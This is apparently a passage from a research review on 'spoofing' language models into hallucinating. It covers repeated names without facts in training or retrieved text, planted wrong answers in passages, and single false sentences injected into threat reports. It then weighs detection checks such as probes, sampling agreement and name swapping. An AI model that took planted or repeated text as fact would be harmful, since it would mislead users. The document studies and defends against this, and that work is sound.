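where r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average when repeated. For truth ratings by Qwen, the offset was 0.91 and the tilt was −0.225 at the higher randomness setting. A statement that Qwen rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.4 after repetition, while one it rated 6 would rise to only about 6.5.

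They conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect and Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because Gemma's largest increase was in truth and Qwen's was in importance. I find this distinction a bit weak, because three of Gemma's four ratings rose substantially and Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's. Qwen is more interesting for spoofing anyway, since all of its ratings rose, which is roughly what we would expect if repetition made a thing seem familiar in general.

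The design compares statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen. The model did not rate the posts that appeared once, so a single appearance might have produced the whole effect. The model had also been responding to the repeated post throughout the first phase. If it reshared the post approvingly three times, a higher truth rating could come from consistency with its own replies, which were still in the conversation.

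The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves, while repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together accounted for 6%. The experiment is evidence that repetition within a context can change some models' judgements but not others'. It didn't measure anything inside the models, and it repeated claims rather than bare names. The models were also supposed to give a rating every time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether repetition makes them less likely to say "I don't know".

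### Documents that name the entity but lack the answer

Search results often mention the right entity but leave out the fact in question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. The answer need not be true, so a page that wrongly says Oskeld was born in Turin is sufficient. A list of exhibitors is insufficient because it doesn't give a birthplace.

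In an example from a later summary by two of the researchers, a user asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. An article about broken links is relevant because it explains the error thoroughly, but it is insufficient because it never mentions the laboratory.

Joren and colleagues measured how often models abstained from answering questions with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident and so more likely to hallucinate.

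Those drops are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover all the questions, including those whose documents contained the answer. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient to answer the question. A model that rightly declined to guess about current events, then answered when given the right page, would show much the same drop.

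The later summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The added context may not explain the whole increase, because the first rate seems to cover every question in the dataset and the second only those with insufficient documents. Questions for which a search engine can't find sufficient documents may be harder to begin with.

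In a smaller set of 115 questions, labelled by people, 52 had insufficient context. In many of these, the context named an entity from the question but didn't answer the question. The five models abstained on 50% to 73% of the 52 questions and gave wrong answers to 15% to 40%. So models do sometimes answer when the text is on topic but incomplete. But there is no rate for the same 52 questions without documents, so these figures can't show that the documents caused the answers.

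The overall results for one model, Mistral 7B, point the other way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts, adding documents raised the model's abstention rate slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%, and cut its wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2%. On a second dataset, abstention fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, but wrong answers also fell, so the additional answers were, on balance, correct.

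### The same question with different documents

Keeping the question fixed and changing only the documents avoids this problem. Setiawan (2026) did this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, using three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the "missing" condition, the prompt contained five passages that the search system ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Many of them probably named the entity in the question.

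When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked the information, they answered at most 1% of these questions. When they had the option to abstain but not that instruction, they answered under 4% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% on one dataset. On the other dataset, it abstained on 95% of questions with no passages and on 97% or more with five passages that were about the right subject but insufficient.

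The models behaved very differently when a passage contained a wrong answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Even with the instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of the time on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

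Setiawan sorted all 2,350 answers in the misleading condition, across five ways of prompting or checking the models. About 60% repeated the planted name, 4% gave the right answer and 36% gave something else. He labels the last group hallucinations, but it would include names copied from the other four passages, so the share of invented answers is at most 36% and could be far lower.

This is fairly good evidence against spoofing by retrieved text in these small models, at least under strict instructions. All the prompts told the models to answer only from the passages, so they just had to check whether the text contained an answer, and the familiarity of the name need not have mattered. A search that returns twenty lists about Oskeld might have more effect on a chatbot that is also allowed to answer from memory.

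The earlier findings on text in the prompt are mixed. In *MemoReason*, familiar names did not consistently affect abstention. Fu and colleagues found that a false but related sentence made the model they tested more inclined to say it could answer. Neither experiment varied how often a name appeared.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google retrieval system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. This should reduce how often a model gets a question with incomplete documents. For an obscure person like Oskeld, though, the extra searches could just as easily return more pages that contain her name but no other information about her. If repeating a name in the prompt does make it more familiar to the model, such a system would need a reliable check for sufficient context.

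### One assertion against many mentions

A single sentence can completely change a model's answer, and this is easy to mistake for an effect of exposure. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had language models read reports about hacking campaigns and list the groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved. He then added one sentence to each of 45 reports and retested two low-cost models.

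| Added sentence | Outcome | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the attack used a false vulnerability | Model links it to the attack | 95.6% | 100% |
| Attributes the attack to a different organisation | Model accepts the organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Mentions a false vulnerability, marked as unrelated to the case | Model links it to the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

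The models were about as confident in these false entities as in the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek's model gave the false entities an average confidence of 98, and GLM's gave them 86. Repeated sampling didn't help catch them either, because they reappeared in about 89% of samples.

None of this required repetition. For spoofing, a sentence that asserted a link to a vulnerability worked in nearly every case, while one that mentioned a vulnerability but denied any link worked in far fewer. Both put a false name into the report, so what the text claims about a name evidently matters much more here than whether the name appears. Still, DeepSeek's 26.7% suggests that a mention can occasionally be enough, even with a disclaimer.

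It is also debatable whether these are errors. The task was to report what a document says, and the model copied the altered document's claim that the attack used the false vulnerability. A model could detect the problem only from prior information about the attack or from a conflict elsewhere in the report.

Models rarely invented entries when working from the unaltered reports. Qian estimates that about 66% of their mistaken entries were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Extraction tasks encourage copying, so inventions would presumably make up a larger share of errors on open questions. Still, a study that counts every wrong answer after retrieval as a hallucination could attribute a lot of copying to spoofing.

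Groups that a report named more often were more likely to be the right ones. Once Qian controlled for the number of mentions, the confidence stated by DeepSeek's model had no remaining relationship with whether it was correct. Perhaps its confidence partly reflects how often a name appears in the document. That would be sensible, because reports name the main culprit repeatedly, but a page full of bare mentions could then mislead the model. However, the counts came from ordinary reports, where the most frequently named groups also have the most written about them. Testing the idea would require adding mentions that give no new information.

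### When the model supplies the repetition

A long conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers. *HalluHard* (2026) counted the incorrect references in models' first answers to research questions and checked how many reappeared in later turns. For GPT-5.2, 34 of 166 did (20%), compared with 19 of 152 (12.5%) for the version that reasons before answering. The figures were 16 of 299 (about 5%) for GPT-5 and 10 of 256 (about 4%) for Claude Opus 4.5.

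The first version of a made-up reference is an invention. Later versions may be copies of it, as with false statements that a model memorises from its own training attempts, although a model can also make the same mistake twice independently. This reverses the order of events in spoofing, because the fabrication comes first and leads to the exposure.

The two could still reinforce each other. Suppose that a model invents a monograph on Oskeld, mentions it in three answers, and is then asked who published it. If repetition raises the familiarity signal, the model might be less likely to decline to answer than at the start. The counts in *HalluHard* can't settle this because they track whether a false reference returns, not whether it leads to new false details. An experimenter could ask the same question in a fresh conversation and compare how often the model declines. But the earlier answers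 would also have asserted that the book exists, so the comparison would need a version in which the title appears just as often without that claim.

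## Checks that separate exposure from knowledge

A check that measures only familiarity can't prevent spoofing, because repetition inflates familiarity. Even on ordinary names, the familiarity gate Brzezinka tested left most errors in place. Other checks examine the particular fact, the evidence in the prompt, or the training data. Researchers have tested most of these on ordinary hallucinations but apparently none on a name repeated without facts, so we can only infer their resistance to spoofing from the information they use.

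| Check | What it reads | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a fact | Activations at the name or just before the answer | Before the answer | Labelled questions for training |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to one question | After the answers | Often 5 to 15 extra answers |
| Entity detector | Activations at each token the model writes | During the answer | Expensive labels for training |
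| Self-knowledge training | The model's judgement of whether it can answer | Before the answer | A training run, then one short extra question |
| Name swap | Answers to renamed copies of the prompt | After a first answer | Three extra answers |
| Source for each claim | Outside documents | After the answer | Searches for every claim |
| Duplicate removal | Training text | Before training | One pass over the data |
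| Fine-tuning traces | Activations before and after training | After training | Access to both versions of the model |

### Probes for a particular fact

An ideal gate would depend on K(e, r), the model's ability to recall the requested fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing probes measure this ability. They had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

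A large change means the answer depended on something the model associates with the name, as when it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues call these errors *associated*. A small change means the model would have given much the same answer for anybody, and they call these errors *unassociated*. The table shows how well different detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, measured by AUROC.

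| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views contain no information about the fact in question, yet they do nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors, so the probes' success there may come mostly from familiarity. On associated errors, where page views are useless, the probes score only 0.58 to 0.69, which is probably a better guide to how well they detect knowledge of the fact itself. This test is a little harder than it should be, because the cutoff for "associated" was the average change for correct answers, which selects errors that resemble correct answers.

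*PARALLAX* (2026) applies a similar control to other hallucination detectors. It treats a high score as a possible artefact if a baseline that uses only the text scores within 0.05 of it. Anyone who builds a probe for K should add a baseline that uses only familiarity.

If the exhibitor lists made Maren Oskeld's name familiar but gave it no associations, a guess about her birthplace would be unassociated. These probes would detect it only if they measure more than familiarity. If the lists linked her to Bergen and the model answered "Bergen", the error would be associated, and the probes would probably miss it. A probe at the name itself seems most likely to fail, while one at the last token might do better because the model has tried to retrieve the fact by then.

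A probe also has to predict recall under the conditions in which the model will answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model can recall directly from those it can recall only after thinking. If a probe is used before the thinking starts to decide whether the model should answer, the model could decline questions it would have got right.

### Agreement among sampled answers

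Agreement checks sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of fabrication. *SAC3* (2023) spells out the assumption: a model that has the knowledge gives similar answers, while one that lacks it gives answers that diverge. If the model gives answer i with probability p_i, the chance that two samples agree is

$$A = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose three hundred pages say Oskeld was born in Turin. Training makes "Turin" more likely after her name whether or not the claim is true. Its probability might reach 0.95, which would make A about 0.90. A well-learned true answer would give similar values. If the pages contain only her name, training hasn't favoured any town. A model choosing evenly among twenty plausible towns would have an A of 0.05, and the check would easily detect the guessing.

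Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly the check fails on repeated errors. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's top answer. *Semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It could hardly do better than chance on the latter, since the researchers had picked errors on which the samples agreed. As models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, while varying errors became much rarer.

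Tan and colleagues did not test where self-consistent errors come from, and repeated falsehoods are only one possible source. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), small models learned about invented people whose surnames predicted an attribute, such as a birthplace, with a probability ρ that the researchers varied. As ρ rose, methods that use the models' confidence or activations became much worse at detecting hallucinations. The models had also learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but they did this less often as ρ rose.

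Those unfamiliar people were absent from the training text, so a surname alone was enough to produce a confident answer. Changing ρ changed what the surnames predicted, not how many biographies the models were trained on, so the fall in abstention came from association rather than exposure. The guesses about Oskeld might therefore not scatter even if her name only ever appeared in bare lists, because a Norwegian-sounding surname could draw most of them to one or two towns.

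Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, on real factual questions. They measured association by how often the entities in a question and an answer share a Wikipedia article:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

Answers with a higher J were more consistent over ten samples, and the models were more confident in them. But J would miss Oskeld's case. If all 300 pages that name her also name Bergen, and Bergen appears on 30,000 pages, J is only 0.01, even though her name is very strongly associated with the city because it never appears without it.

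A subject's popularity alone doesn't seem to explain consistent hallucinations. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, for predicting highly consistent hallucinations from popularity. This fits the earlier evidence that what a name appears with can matter more than how often it appears.

A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through another model and combined probes on both. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding the 70B Llama raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. But two models trained on the same exhibitor lists could share an inflated familiarity with the names on them. An older model, trained before the lists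 appeared, might therefore be a better check on Oskeld than a newer, stronger one.

### Scoring entities during generation

Detectors can also act while the model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token by how likely it is to belong to a fabricated name, date or citation. The simplest version computes

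$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b),$$

where h_i is the model's state at token i, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The model computes h_i anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost when it runs.

Labelling is the expensive part, because Claude 4 Sonnet had to search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the weight-adjusting version caught 72% of the fabricated ones.

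Scores that use only the model's word probabilities take less compute but work less well. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested five of these scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Plain word probability had an AUROC of 0.57, while the best method, which also accounted for context and uncertainty about earlier words, reached 0.78.

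The detector of Obeso and colleagues may still work when repeated exposure has made an entity seem familiar to the model. A biography is about one person throughout, so the subject's fame can't explain why the detector flags one date in it and not another. Some of the training prompts asked about famous people, so the detector was also trained on false details about familiar names. But it is weakest on false relations between real things, and the example contains an error of this kind, since Oskeld and Turin both exist and only the connection between them is false.

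### Training a model to judge its own knowledge

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Their method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, states whether it knows each answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate self-judgement. The method then shifts the model's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeats the process.

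Accuracy of self-judgement is a misleading score, since a model that gets 90% of questions right can be right about itself 90% of the time by always saying yes. Park and colleagues instead used

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA),$$

where H is how often the model says yes to questions it gets right, FA is how often it says yes to questions it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that always says yes gains nothing, because H and FA are equal.

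Training raised d′ for Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95. The published rates imply that the model said yes to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and to 71% and 31% afterwards. The improvement carried over to a prompt that simply allowed "I don't know" and had not been used in training.

Park and colleagues also tried to rule out cue familiarity as an explanation. They taught a 1.5B model half of a set of question-and-answer pairs about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

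Using invented events rules out familiarity from the original training, but not from the new lessons. The model got about 51% of the fictional questions right, which suggests that the test included both the half it had studied and the half it hadn't. If so, the questions it knew were also the ones it had seen, and a model that relied on familiarity would look self-aware. The test lacked questions the model had seen repeatedly without answers, like the special problems in Schunn and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The share of accurate self-judgements also fell from 54% to 49%, even though d′ rose.

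Self-knowledge training might therefore be vulnerable to spoofing, because it rewards any signal that predicts success on ordinary trivia, including familiarity. A developer could make familiarity less useful by adding training questions about names that appear often without facts, where the model earns points only by declining to answer. Like the repair of self-judgement described earlier, this training would probably need repeating after each update. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught more of their own hallucinations when they had more of the relevant knowledge, and a model would have very little knowledge to check a claim about Oskeld against.

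### Giving a less specific answer

A model that lacks a fact could also say something vaguer but true, just as a person who doesn't know which town a cyclist comes from might say "Australia". In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) named this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without saying things they lack evidence for.

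In Pythia models, a probe at the last token of a name could tell real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. Another probe, just before the answer, could predict whether the model was about to say something specific or generic. But the models didn't connect these two signals, and gave specific answers about invented people as well as real ones. The larger models assigned higher probability to wrong specific answers than to correct generic ones, while the smallest did the opposite.

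The retreat to vaguer answers is still a proposal, and these are base models that had not been trained to be cautious. It would also be easy to spoof in this form, because Srinivas and colleagues define the boundary of a model's knowledge by whether a name occurred in its training text. In the samples they checked, real names typically appeared hundreds of times and invented ones hardly at all, so three hundred bare lists that included Oskeld would put it on the "known" side. A retreat triggered by a fact-level check would be safer. It would also make mistakes less harmful, because a model that wrongly treated a fact as unknown could still give the country. It would need some limit on vagueness, though, since an answer like "She was born in her hometown" is true of nearly everyone.

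### Swapping the names in the evidence

When documents are supposed to contain the answer, a system can test whether the model is really using them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, do this by changing the names:

1. The model answers the question from the original documents.
2. Software replaces the people, organisations and places in the question and documents with invented names, consistently throughout, and shifts the dates. It makes three such copies.
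3. The model answers each copy, and the software translates the answers back into the original names.
4. If fewer than two of the three agree with the original answer, the system abstains.

When the names in the documents are changed, an answer taken from the documents should change with them. The model should not be able to repeat an answer from memory, because it has memorized nothing about "Elian Voss". In one example, a passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The model originally answered "winger", but it answered "no information" for two of the three renamed copies, so the system abstained.

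GPT-5.1's answers before and after the swap matched 80% of the time when the passage supported them, and 22% of the time when it only mentioned the relevant entities, much as a list of exhibitors does. When the researchers used other real names as replacements, the figures were 69% and 48%, so the model's associations with familiar names apparently affected its answers. The procedure took three to four seconds per question.

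Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which sampled answers agreed and the documents looked sufficient. The swap test abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for an agreement check. The agreement check's figure is low partly because they chose questions on which that check fails. On ordinary answerable questions from two datasets, the swap test abstained only 0.3% to 2.9% of the time.

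The swap would remove any familiarity that Oskeld's name gained in training, so it is probably the strongest check here against that kind of exposure. It is much weaker against repetition in the prompt. If twenty retrieved lists name Oskeld, the altered prompt contains twenty mentions of Elian Voss, and any effect of the repetition remains. Suppose the model also guesses Bergen because the lists mention it. In the copies, the software replaces Bergen with "Valdecor", the model guesses Valdecor, and the software translates this back to Bergen, so the check misses the fabrication because the answers agree.

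The test also needs documents. Swapping the name in a bare question would remove real knowledge along with false familiarity.

### Requiring a source, and remembering one

A system can instead require a source for every claim. Obeso and colleagues describe existing systems that split an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. One sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches, so the process is too slow to run while the model writes. The pipeline that labelled their training data works similarly, so its results give some idea of the accuracy. When they tested it on passages with planted errors, it caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

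Exposure alone shouldn't be enough to pass this check. Three hundred lists that name Oskeld but not her birthplace don't support the answer "Turin". The check's weakness is that the model reading the source might accept a page just because it is about the right person. A page that falsely gives her birthplace as Turin would also pass.

People make a version of this check when they remember where they saw a name. Park and colleagues point out that people link what they know to the occasion when they learned it, which helps them judge how far to trust it. They suggest that models may need better memory systems to do the same. But the false fame experiments showed that remembering a source doesn't always help. A citation requirement is stricter, because the page has to state the birthplace. However, a citation doesn't show why the name is familiar to the model, because the system finds the page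 after the model has answered, and the model may never have trained on that page.

### Cleaning and inspecting the training data

Developers can reduce exposure before training by removing duplicate pages. Software commonly finds near-duplicates by breaking each page into short runs of words, then dividing the number of runs two pages share by the number that appear in either. If the result exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, the software keeps only one of the pages.

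Duplicate removal works well against a single list that three hundred sites have copied, since it would leave only one page, but it does little against three hundred different lists. Two yearly lists of 100 exhibitors with 40 names in common share roughly 40 of 160 distinct names, an overlap of 0.25, so both lists stay and Oskeld's name stays in both. Removing exact copies probably does little harm to a model's knowledge, since models learn facts better from varied wording. Nobody appears to have measured how much duplicate removal lowers the familiarity signal for a particular name.

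A developer can check a fine-tuned model for signs of what it trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also added the difference to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the related words included "Culinary". With the difference added, that model answered a request for a joke with a guide to baking cakes.

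An AI agent was given these results and asked to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results identified most of the specific details for only 30% of the models.

A model fine-tuned only on exhibitor lists would probably show traces of glass and trade fairs. These traces might alert a developer to the training, but they wouldn't reveal which names the model had come to recognize without learning facts about them. The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, and lists scattered through pretraining would be at least that diluted. The method is therefore more useful for auditing a suspicious update than for protecting individual answers.

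### The cost of a stricter threshold

The simplest defence is to raise τ, the minimum familiarity a name must have for the model to answer, which a developer can do without adding a new check. But many obscure real entities are no more familiar to the model than a spoofed one. Suppose a hundred names have a familiarity of 0.7. Ten are spoofed, with K near zero, and the other ninety belong to real people about whom the model answers correctly 90% of the time. With τ at 0.5, the model gives 81 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Raising τ to 0.75 prevents all 19 wrong answers but also the 81 right ones.

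A developer who makes a model decline questions about obscure subjects would lose some correct answers, and how many depends on the model. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was right only 5% of the time about the least popular subjects, so declining all those questions would have lost few correct answers. Newer models would lose more. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 200 entities with few statements in Wikidata, 200 with a moderate number and 200 with many. About 76% of GPT-5.4's statements about the most obscure group were correct, close to the 79% for the best documented group, though they covered fewer of the facts (24% compared with 39%). A strict familiarity threshold would therefore suppress mostly true statements about the obscure group.

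Fact-level checks also make mistakes. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Obeso and colleagues used their detector to stop Llama 3.3 70B whenever an answer looked fabricated. When this reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount, the model also lost about half of its correct answers.
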